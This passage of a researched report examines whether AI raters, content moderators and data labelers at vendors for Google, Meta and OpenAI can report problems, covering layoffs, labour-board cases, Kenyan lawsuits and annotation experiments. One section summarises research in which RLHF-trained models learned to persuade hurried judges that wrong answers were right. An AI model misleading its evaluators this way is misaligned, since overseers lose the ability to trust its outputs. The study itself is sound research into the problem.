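Google replied that the raters worked for Hitachi, which was responsible for their employment conditions. It also said it chooses suppliers carefully, expects them to treat workers fairly and audits their compliance with its code of conduct. An audit could have given Google its own view of the dispute, but Google did not say whether it had audited GlobalLogic over these events. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Neither Fraizer nor Eidelson reports any statement from Hitachi.

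### Medical answers, looser rules and layoffs

In September 2025 the Guardian published interviews with raters who described many of the same pressures as Stackhouse had two years earlier. According to Futurism, one said she had to work faster while dealing with sensitive medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a newly diagnosed person sitting in a car and searching for the text she was editing. Futurism does not report whether she raised her concern with GlobalLogic, so its account does not show that anyone blocked or ignored a warning.

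Google again answered that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does not directly affect its algorithms or models. This description fits scoring answers better than editing them. If a rater corrects an answer and the lab trains on the corrected text, her mistakes can enter the training data without a reward model in between. Levario also rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions that Fraizer says Google used to train its products. Google's statement referred to "quality raters", so it may not have covered this kind of work.

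Raters also told the Guardian that the rules on hateful content had become looser. Google might overlook a medical error, but it would presumably have known about a deliberate change to its own policy, so raters who complained about the change would not have been telling the company anything new. They could, however, have told Google what the new rules allowed in practice, including cases that the people who wrote them had not imagined. A lab can reasonably reject raters' views on what the rules should allow and still need their examples.

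By then GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of the raters, according to CCStartup's *Google contractor GlobalLogic laid off over 200 AI raters in August* (2025), which draws on an investigation by Wired. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Fired as Company Clamps Down on Organizing* (2025) links the layoffs to the union drive in its headline, and several workers suspected that the company was using the layoffs to silence organisers. But internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was also training AI systems to replace raters. The workforce had already shrunk from about 1,800 in January to about 1,400 in May. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Wired, and Google repeated that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the raters' employers.

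A list of the people laid off would help test the workers' suspicion, but none is public. Suppose 70 of the 1,400 raters belonged to the union. If GlobalLogic had chosen 200 people without regard to membership, about ten of them would have been members. Thirty would be very hard to explain by chance, though the company could still argue that the members happened to work on projects that were ending. Even without a list, raters who stayed had reason to be more cautious, because they had seen outspoken colleagues lose their jobs and then hundreds of others follow.

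### What the labor board has decided

The union's charges have produced very little so far. The NLRB has two public pages on the Appen cases, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023) and a 2024 page with the same title. It also has two on the GlobalLogic cases, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) and a second page with that title.

| Charge filed | Companies named | Main allegations | Latest known status |
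|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Google and Appen | Dismissals, coercive statements | Open in April 2025 |
| 29 January 2024 | Google and Appen | Coercive rules | Open in February 2025 |
| 18 February 2025, amended 30 May | GlobalLogic and Hitachi | Retaliation, coercive rules | Open in December 2025 |
| 30 May 2025 | GlobalLogic and Hitachi | Dismissal | Open in April 2026 |

None of the four pages listed a ruling or settlement at those dates. An open charge is an unresolved allegation, so these pages do not show whether any of the companies broke the law. The two later charges name Hitachi instead of Google, so even a victory for the workers might not have required Google to do anything.

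Part of the delay arose because President Trump fired a member of the board in January 2025, which left it without enough members to decide cases. But the first Appen charge had been open for 19 months by then, and the agency's staff investigate charges before the board's members hear them. A rater deciding whether to speak up would have to allow for a delay of years, during which she might need to find other work. The six Appen raters got their jobs back quickly because Appen gave way, not because the board ruled in their favour.

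In April 2026 the board did rule against Google in a related dispute, finding that it had broken the law by refusing to bargain with the union during negotiations with Accenture, as The Stand's *NLRB affirms Google's obligation to bargain* (2026) reports. The case concerned Accenture's content staff, not GlobalLogic's raters. The board also declined to reconsider issues that Google had raised, or could have raised, in an earlier proceeding over the union's right to represent those workers, so it did not re-examine how much control Google has over its vendors' staff.

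The ruling nevertheless weakens Google's standard reply that a vendor's workers are the vendor's responsibility. If the board treated Google as a joint employer of its raters too, Google might have to discuss time limits directly with their union. The board has made no such finding about the raters at Appen or GlobalLogic, and Google has fought similar rulings in court.

### Whether any guideline changed

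No public account identifies a Google rating guideline that changed because raters objected to it. The documented gains were higher pay at Appen, the six reinstatements and perhaps the end of one unpleasant project at Accenture. The best-known guideline change ended the skip rule, which raters had used to avoid tasks they could not judge.

This is weaker evidence that raters' feedback was blocked than it seems, because the press would report a dismissal but not a clearer sentence in a rating manual. Google told Alba that it had spent years refining its testing, training and feedback processes, and some revisions may well have begun with a rater's comment. But raters who never heard what happened to their comments could not have known whether they had led to changes.

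## How African content moderators and data labelers organized

In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, led an attempt to unionise his colleagues at the vendor Sama, which dismissed him. Since then, data workers in Kenya have formed a union and an association, sued Sama and its client Meta, and described their work to foreign reporters. They have mostly asked for better pay, secure jobs and treatment for trauma, but they have also given information that an AI lab could have used, about unclear rules, neglected languages and people who did not seem to know that a camera was recording them.

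### Daniel Motaung's dismissal and lawsuit

Motaung's group took its demands to management first. More than 100 workers joined and threatened to strike unless Sama improved pay and conditions, TIME magazine reported in 2022. In its letter dismissing Motaung, Sama wrote that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Both reasons may have played a part, since managers could have regarded the strike threat as coercion. The letter shows that Sama's managers were thinking about their client when they removed a worker, but not that Facebook asked for the dismissal. Nobody has established that managers at Google's vendors were thinking about Google when they removed workers.

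Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists his allegations, including human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. He wants moderators in Kenya to get support similar to what Facebook offers employees elsewhere. A month after he filed, lawyers for the two companies asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, arguing that he could prejudice the case. About 80 nonprofits backed him.

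Meta also argued that a Kenyan court could not hear a case against companies incorporated in the United States and Ireland. Justice Jacob Gakeri rejected this argument in February 2023, ruling that it would be premature to dismiss the case, according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). Motaung got permission to serve his papers on Meta abroad only in January 2024, 20 months after he sued.

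### The labelers who read toxic text for OpenAI

Around the end of 2021, about three dozen Sama workers labeled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hatred so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognize such text. This work was much closer to rating a chatbot than Facebook moderation was. TIME, which investigated the project in January 2023, saw a document in which a labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether an ambiguous story counted as sexual violence. The document contained no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Someone at the vendor could therefore ask the lab about a category in writing, but it is unknown whether the lab answered or clarified the category for everyone else.

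OpenAI also asked Sama to collect images, including some of a kind that is illegal in the United States. Sama told TIME that its East Africa team quickly raised concerns with executives, who stopped the image work and cancelled the rest of the project. OpenAI said it had never wanted the illegal images and that the two companies had miscommunicated.

According to Sama, an internal complaint reached people who could act on it, and they did. Nobody was punishing the labelers, but as a result most of them moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs, as Vota recounts. The "East Africa team" may have meant managers, so the episode shows that Sama's executives would listen to someone in Nairobi, but not necessarily to a labeler.

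In July 2023 four former workers on the project asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate how Sama had treated them and to regulate outsourced technology work. The project had ended more than a year earlier, so there were no guidelines left for them to correct.

### A union and a second lawsuit

Workers who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi on 1 May 2023 and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They wanted better pay, proper mental health care and a way to bargain. Members later helped write the audit of moderators' contracts.

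Most of Sama's Facebook moderators had just lost their jobs. The company cut about 200 positions in January 2023 as its moderation hub closed. Nothias attributes the closure to Meta, while Vota describes Sama as leaving the business. Meta's new vendor was Majorel, based in Luxembourg.

That March, moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel over the dismissals, and 183 of them eventually joined the case. In an early version of the petition, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they allege that Majorel told its recruiters to avoid anyone from Sama, that the companies ended the contract to penalise workers for organising and speaking up, and that "redundancy" was a pretext. If they are right about the recruiters, a moderator who angers one vendor can lose her chance of working for the next. Many of the moderators were migrants, and some lost their work permits along with their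 jobs.

The courts have mostly decided who can be sued and where.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The labour court keeps Meta in Motaung's case |
| June 2023 | In interim orders, the labour court tells Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide medical and psychological care |
| December 2023 | The labour court declines to hold Meta in contempt |
| January 2024 | The labour court lets Motaung serve his papers on Meta abroad |
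| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal confirms that the labour court can hear both cases |
| February 2026 | The labour court postpones its expected rulings in both cases |

In the Kenyan case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. Many raters also work in a lab's tools and under its guidelines. If other courts reasoned the same way, a lab could not easily treat raters' complaints as the vendor's business, as Google has done. But the ruling came early in the case and does not bind courts in other countries.

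The moderators have had more trouble getting money than legal standing. Meta agreed to mediation in August 2023, but the talks failed within two months. Africanews (2023) reported that lawyers for Meta and Sama said they had thought the talks were going well until the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, wrote to them in protest. Mutemi accused the companies of buying time. Foxglove, a British group supporting the moderators, said in *Back to court* (2023) that Meta and Sama had ignored two orders to keep paying wages. The court refused to find Meta in contempt, but it gave the moderators 45 days to amend their application and promised to prioritize the case, according to DW's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*.

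ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court paving the way for moderators'* reports that Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024. Meta then asked the labour court to wait while it went to the Supreme Court, but Justice Nduma Nderi refused, according to Mwananchi. He was due to rule in both moderators' cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Nothias still counted both cases as ongoing in late March. In November the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that Mutemi leads, was still calling for compensation.

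The size of the claim is uncertain. Africanews and ABC News report that the moderators want $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. Nothias gives the same figure for a restitution fund that other plaintiffs want for victims of hateful posts, so some reports may have mixed up the two cases. In a newer suit, 30 former moderators are asking for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million shillings (a little under $1 million) each. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of them, known in court by a code name, accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating workers and dismissing those who did not comply.

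### Posts in languages that few moderators could read

People harmed by Facebook posts made the most specific demand about languages. In December 2022, two Ethiopian researchers, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and a Kenyan human rights group sued Meta in Kenya's High Court. They say Facebook spread hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war and removed them too slowly or not at all. Fisseha received death threats on Facebook after he wrote about violence by all sides. Abrham says he reported posts attacking his father, a professor, and that Facebook removed none of them until after gunmen had killed his father. The plaintiffs want Meta to stop promoting hateful posts, set up a restitution fund, and employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures.

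Sama did employ some people with that knowledge. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes an Ethiopian moderator, called Wabe in the article, who had taught science at a university. Within weeks of starting, he saw friends' faces in the material he was reviewing. Someone like Wabe may recognise a place, a nickname or a coded threat that a person writing guidelines in California would miss. The work is also more distressing for him, because the victims may be people he knows.

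If Meta had too few moderators like Wabe to notice the fault, fear and NDAs are not the main explanation for what went wrong, and a better reporting channel for moderators would not have helped much. People inside Meta may also have known about the problem already. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, told the US Congress in 2021 that Facebook was fuelling ethnic violence in Ethiopia. According to Nothias, she argued that the documents showed the company had done little to stop it.

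Meta contested the Kenyan court's jurisdiction in this case too, and lost in April 2025. The plaintiffs can now take their claims to trial, where Meta's records might show what moderators reported.

### The Data Labelers Association and the global alliance

Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company and then worked a second job, posing as an AI companion and exchanging sexual messages with strangers. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh NDAs. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events so far, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. Many of the speakers did not give their full names.

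Narrower NDAs would mainly help labelers talk to each other and to outsiders, not to the lab. Labelers in Nairobi can already find each other, which is an advantage over raters who work alone in American homes. Koebler writes that nearly everyone he spoke to there had done data labeling or moderation or knew someone who had, including a driver who was taking him to interview a labeler.

Moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025, with support from the federation UNI Global Union. They demand living wages, long-term counselling, limits on exposure to traumatic material and realistic quotas. Realistic quotas could also improve accuracy, as longer AETs could for raters. A cross-border alliance makes sense when a client can move the same work to another country, but its members still have to win recognition one workplace at a time. In January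 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, who serve Meta and do some AI training, went on strike for union recognition and better pay, as Silva notes.

### The footage from Meta's glasses

Sama's labelers also worked on Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. They described images and videos to train the glasses' AI to recognise objects and scenes. Some of this footage came from bedrooms and bathrooms. According to Fortune (2026), the labelers received it because users had opted into sharing data for AI training.

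The labelers spoke to the press well before Sama lost the contract. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses say they see users' most intimate* (2026) records that two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published their accounts on 27 February 2026. Sama issued its redundancy notices 48 days later. The reporters had interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at different levels, including several who worked with video and images, according to Ars Technica's *Workers report watching Ray-Ban Meta-shot footage of people using the bathroom* (2026). That is a large number of people to speak out at a firm with strict confidentiality agreements. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See While Using Meta's AI* (2026) quotes the reporters' account of meeting a man at a Nairobi hotel who "could lose everything" if his employer found out.

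The labelers told the reporters they had seen people undress, have sex and use the toilet, and had also seen bank cards. One reasoned that the people in the videos could not have known they were recording, because otherwise they would not have made the videos. Another described footage from glasses that a man had apparently left on a bedside table before his wife walked in and undressed.

Meta knew that people reviewed footage, because its privacy policies mention human review, and it says it gets clear consent. It may have known much less about how often the wearer seemed unaware of the camera, or how often the camera recorded someone else who had not consented. The labelers could have given Meta a rough count of apparently accidental recordings if its labelling form had included a box for them.

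They had reasons not to volunteer this. In *Meta Had the Worst Possible Response When Its Workers Were Watching Naked*, Landymore quotes a labeler who told the newspapers, "If you start asking questions, you are gone." The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* states that labelers had no way to flag footage they thought someone had recorded without consent. It gives no source, so Sama or Meta may have had a channel that the labelers did not know about or trust.

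Going to the press brought quick results. Britain's privacy regulator wrote to Meta in early March to ask how it handled the footage. American consumers sued, alleging that Meta had falsely advertised the glasses' privacy. On 31 March, Kenya's data protection office confirmed that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to HapaKenya (2026). Several authorities now had reason to ask questions that a labeler could not safely ask at work, though none of this establishes that Meta broke the law.

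### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta paused its work with Sama in March after the allegations, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026), and then ended the contract. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees in Nairobi six days' notice that they would lose their jobs. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that most of them worked on the Meta programme and that Sama had tried to keep it.

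Meta told the BBC that it ended the work because Sama did not meet its standards, but declined to say which ones. Sama replied that it had always met its clients' operational, security and quality standards and that nobody had told it otherwise. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who is also one of the moderators suing Meta, has spoken to labelers on the project. He said he thought Meta meant "standards of secrecy" and was retaliating because workers had spoken out. Meta did not respond to the allegation of retaliation.

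The March pause makes it very likely that the publicity contributed to the decision, but it does not show that Meta wanted to punish anyone. A company facing a privacy scandal, a lawsuit and two regulators might stop the work that caused the trouble without any ill will toward the labelers. Meta's explanation and Wambalo's could both be true if confidentiality was the standard Meta thought Sama had failed to meet.

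It would help to know what Meta did with the footage afterwards. If it stopped people from reviewing intimate recordings, or filtered them out before review, privacy was probably a real concern. If it sent the same kind of footage to another vendor under the same rules, the leak would look more important. Letters between Meta and Sama from before 27 February would also help, because any complaints about quality in them would support Meta's explanation.

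### How much a vendor depends on its clients

Sama had worked for Meta since 2017. Sama has not disclosed the value of its last contract, but TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes the work as supporting a large share of the Nairobi workforce. Other vendors also depend heavily on single clients. Silva, writing for the Dutch research group SOMO in 2026, found that one client can provide between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors, and Amazon apparently uses 18 of them. A lab with that many suppliers can replace one fairly easily, but a vendor may not survive losing 48% of its revenue.

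Clients' checks on vendors also influence how vendors treat their workers. Amazon's cloud business recommends data-labelling vendors to its customers and screens those vendors on matters such as cybersecurity and whether their employees sign NDAs. Silva found no sign that Amazon checks working conditions. A vendor that wants Amazon's recommendation therefore has a clear reason to make its workers sign NDAs, but no comparable reason to set up a good complaints channel.

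Clients also leave when no worker has complained. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google moved to end its work with the vendor, reportedly to keep its plans from a rival. Google had paid Scale AI about $150 million a year, around a fifth of the vendor's revenue. A month later, Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. In March 2024, Scale AI had closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Kenya, Nigeria and other countries with little explanation. No public evidence connects this to organising. Majorel told the Kenyan court in October 2023 that it was making all its moderators redundant, according to Foxglove. Data workers often lose their jobs in large groups, so the 1,108 job losses that followed a leak do not by themselves prove retaliation.

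*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama gave the lawsuits as a reason in a letter to its creditors. It had also lost a major contract seven months earlier, and a company in liquidation may prefer to blame the people suing it. The two causes are hard to separate, because legal costs are much easier to bear while a large client is still paying.

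The liquidation also makes it more important whether the courts hold Meta responsible. Moderators who win against Sama may have to share what is left with its other creditors, so a judgment against Sama alone could be worth very little. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*, reports that the Oversight Lab has asked for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group argues that the current model leaves workers pursuing claims against a contractor while the company that benefits avoids liability.

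### What other workers may have concluded

Organising got the moderators results that complaints to team leads had not. Kenyan courts accepted that the moderators could sue Meta, regulators began to look into Meta's glasses, and the public learned how the company trained them. Sama also said publicly that it regretted taking on content moderation. But no public account describes the union, the association or the lawsuits changing a moderation rule or labelling guideline.

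Even without knowing why Meta left, a labeler at another vendor could reasonably conclude that talking to a reporter may put everyone out of work. The earlier calculation of whether a rater speaks up weighed her own losses against her concern for the model's users. She may also care about her colleagues, and that concern can keep her quiet. Suppose Sama's workers earned $300 a month and would each need two months to find another job. Losing the contract would then cost 1,108 people about $665,000 in total. If a labeler thinks that speaking to the press carries a 1% risk of this, the expected cost to her colleagues is about $6,650. If she gives their losses one-twentieth of the weight she gives her own, that adds about $332 to her expected cost of speaking. By comparison, a 2% risk of losing only her own job adds $12.

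The $300 is close to what Sama paid for work at the centre, about $301 a month, which is roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Vota describes a study in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly divided 1,115 young Nairobi applicants for Sama's training. Those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more a month than the comparison group. Those who got only the training earned no more than the comparison group after two and a half years. Losing a job at Sama can therefore mean a large drop in income. People who had left Sama still reported higher earnings, but they left one at a time and may have been the most employable, whereas the 1,108 went looking for work in the same city in the same month.

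It is unknown whether the layoffs have made other workers quieter. Researchers could compare how many labelers agreed to interviews before and after April 2026, or check whether the Data Labelers Association gained or lost members. Some people have not been silenced. Besides the 30 former moderators in the newer suit, more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

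But all of these people are former workers, who can no longer lose the job they are complaining about. They may still fear an NDA or a blacklist, but they risk less by speaking up than current workers do. They can give a court good evidence about how a company treated them, but they are much less useful to a lab that wants to correct a guideline, because they no longer see the current version. Motaung, for example, worked as a moderator in 2019 and took his complaints about the job to court in 2022.

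## Experiments on instructions, time limits and feedback from annotators

Public accounts of Google's raters and of African data workers mention no guideline that changed because workers objected to it. How much this harms models depends on how much such objections would have improved the data. Researchers can test that by changing the instructions, the judges or the workers' chance to reply, and measuring label quality. Most of these researchers have used small academic tasks, and they usually call the workers "annotators".

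### How instructions shape the data

For many tests of how well a model understands language, online workers write the questions, following instructions that include a few samples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 such tests. On average, 73% of a test's sample questions shared one short word pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions the workers wrote. In a set of questions about the duration of events, all the samples used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

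"How long" is also a natural way to ask about duration, so the researchers had ten graduate students write questions with and without samples. The pattern appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with samples and 38% of those written without. In a second task, about which words in a text refer to the same thing, the figures were 32% and 8%. The group was small, but the differences are large.

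The pattern also affected models. Parmar and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger model only on questions that followed the pattern. On six tests both models took, the smaller model averaged about 53 points on new questions with the pattern and 44 on questions without it. The larger model had a smaller gap, averaging 54 and 50. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap for both models. These models had fewer than a billion parameters, and today's far larger ones may be even less sensitive to the pattern.

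A worker would have had little reason to complain about the samples, because each question she wrote was acceptable and she did not see what everyone else was writing. Rothschild and colleagues think annotators are well placed to notice trends in a dataset, such as a missing group of people, but annotators need to see a good part of the dataset to do that. The requester, the person who posts the task, could have found the fault by counting repeated phrases. A good test score would not have revealed it, because the test questions had the same pattern as the training questions.

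Vague rules cause a different problem, because people interpret them differently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, each judged whether 100 texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, it rose to 0.64. They had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves, which probably exaggerates the gain. But most of the recent AI models they tested, which had no such advantage, also agreed with them more under the new rules. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

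Agreement among annotators does not show that the rules are right, and the effect of better labels on a model is even harder to measure. For reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports substantial gains on every benchmark from preferences that were well structured, verified and guided by clear protocols. Because these changes were made together, the gain from the protocols alone is unknown. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the relationship between annotation quality and later performance as unclear.

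### Hurried judges and persuasive answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF made models more accurate or only more convincing. They used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers read the model's choice between two answers about a passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. For each task, the researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 sampled questions, without telling the judges which was which.

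| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages; people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages; chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

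Time pressure probably contributed to the errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But Wen and colleagues gave everyone on a task the same limit, so we can't tell from their experiment how many errors more time would have prevented. The judgements behind the reward for the model in the first row came from people with no time limit, so hurried ratings did not teach it to persuade people. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

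A rater who is fooled by a wrong answer can't report the error. After the model was trained with RLHF, the freelancers were more often completely confident in a wrong answer about a passage. They could still have reported that three minutes was too short to read the passage. Google's raters made the same kind of complaint in 2023. Such a complaint can be more useful to a lab than a report of one bad answer, because it casts doubt on every rating made under that time limit.

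Adding raters will not necessarily correct the errors of hurried or inexpert ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators' answers leaned in a particular direction instead of varying at random. Removing those annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 online workers to apply the same guidelines as the doctoral students, and the workers agreed with the students less than recent AI models did. This comparison can't isolate one cause, because the students had more training and probably more reason to pay attention.

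### When workers can question the rules

Researchers have been building ways for workers to reply since well before chatbots. *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) describes Revolt, a 2017 system in which workers vote on a label, explain their votes, then read each other's explanations and tag conflicting labels. Sprout, from 2018, sets aside the items on which workers disagree. If the existing instructions can settle a case, it becomes a training example. If not, the requester uses it to improve the instructions.

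Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, note that Revolt's developers saw no gain in accuracy when they asked for justifications but did nothing further with them. Another system, MicroTalk, improved accuracy by showing workers an argument for the opposite answer and letting them reconsider, but buying more labels was better on a fixed budget. Making comments compulsory can also produce unhelpful text, as it did from many workers in an early project.

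Pradhan and colleagues tried asking workers to find the gaps before labelling began. Their method has three steps:

1. Workers read a short instruction, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and search the web for a picture that it does not clearly cover. They give the picture a short description, such as "toy dog".
2. The requester chooses the useful cases and marks each as a yes or a no. The software adds these decisions to the instructions.
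3. Other workers label the images under the new instructions. The requester checks a sample and repeats the first two steps if too many labels are wrong.

The researchers tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 40 images and three questions, each with two possible meanings. Nine workers labelled images under each version of the instructions. The last column below gives their accuracy when the instructions described ambiguous cases without pictures. On average, this worked slightly better than adding pictures.

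| Question and what the requester meant | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
| Fake dog: animals mistaken for dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues and other objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
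| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Average accuracy rose from 72% with no examples to 78% with random examples and 89% with examples of cases the instructions had left ambiguous. About two-thirds of the total gain came from choosing ambiguous cases instead of random ones.

The wolf example shows why a requester cannot rely on a majority vote. In that version, the requester wanted to train a model to avoid animals, so a wolf counted as a dog. With random examples, workers labelled only 15% of the wolves and similar animals as the requester wanted. Across all the ambiguous images, even the majority of nine workers was usually wrong. The workers were giving a sensible answer to the question as written, and knowing what the labels were for would have helped them. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk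 Annotation Practices for NLP*, and 69% said that knowing a confusing question's purpose would have helped them answer it. A vendor that hides a project's purpose behind a code name may therefore get worse data.

The researchers who set the task also learned from a worker. They had been thinking of children's toys when they asked for a "toy dog", but the worker submitted a Chihuahua, and they discovered that the term also means a small breed.

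This took little extra work. For the basic dog question, 15 workers each submitted one example, and the requester only had to click on the useful ones. When workers searched alone, nine of the 15 examples were valid, and four of those were both distinct and useful. When workers could see what others had already found, 14 were valid and five were distinct and useful. The comparison is tiny, but it suggests that a vendor that stops raters from discussing unclear rules may lose some useful reports.

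The gain in accuracy would be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately included many hard images. Judging from the published figures, more than half the images in the wolf task were ambiguous. If only 5% had been, raising accuracy on them from 42% to 90% would have added about 2.4 percentage points overall. A gain of that size could still be well worth having if the ambiguous 5% were questions about drug doses.

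### Using AI models to find unclear rules

When new annotators keep disagreeing with the answer key, the managers of a careful annotation project can retrain them or, preferably, improve the guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) applies the same cycle to AI models. A lab might therefore be able to find the gaps in its guidelines without hearing from raters.

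*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics lessons. Two education experts had written early guidelines for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories, including one for remarks that fitted none of the others. Six AI models from different companies then applied the guidelines to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers looked for the remarks the models disagreed on most.

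They measured disagreement as D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n, where p is the share of models choosing a category, n is the number of models, and the sum covers every category that at least one model chose. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different categories. A five-to-one split gives about 0.25, and an even split between two categories gives about 0.39.

The researchers then tried several ways of using the disputed remarks to improve the guidelines. They tested each new version by having the six models label 4,032 other remarks whose labels the experts had already agreed on.

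| How the guidelines changed | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 53.4% |
| An AI model revised them alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked some of the AI model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the AI model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained 60 disputed remarks each, and an AI model revised the rules | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
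| Experts revised them over six months | About 300 hours, including other project work | 57.8% |

The best method raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with less than six hours of expert time in total. The AI models could identify unclear cases but could not predict which answer the experts wanted, so revising the rules without the experts did not help. Asking the experts to approve or edit finished revisions barely helped, perhaps because the AI model's wording influenced them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that online workers leaned towards labels that an AI model had suggested, though experts may be better at resisting this. A lab that wants a rater's opinion of a rule should probably ask her to judge a difficult case and explain her answer before showing her a proposed change.

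The improvement took more than those six hours. The two experts had already spent six months studying such transcripts and had also produced the answers for the test. The result shows that they could quickly pass on what they knew to AI models, but not that two new raters could have done as well in six hours or that people would find the revised rules easier to follow.

AI models can nevertheless reveal some of the problems that raters might complain about. In Nakamura and colleagues' 14 political science tasks, 13 models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that divided the human annotators as on texts that did not. A lab could look for such disagreements even if its raters never complained.

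This method works much worse when a rule is clear but wrong, because capable models may all follow it and so agree. Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy in the tutoring project either. On the ten categories with the least disagreement, the models scored only 0.66 under the original guidelines, on a measure where 1 is perfect. If a medical guideline clearly states the wrong dose, the lab needs someone who knows the right one and is willing to object. Raters' silence therefore probably harms a lab more when its rules are wrong than when they are vague.

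### What an expert rubric leaves out

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with side-by-side choices on 30 legal tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same three answers in pairs. The 51 lawyers made about 1,500 judgements by each method.

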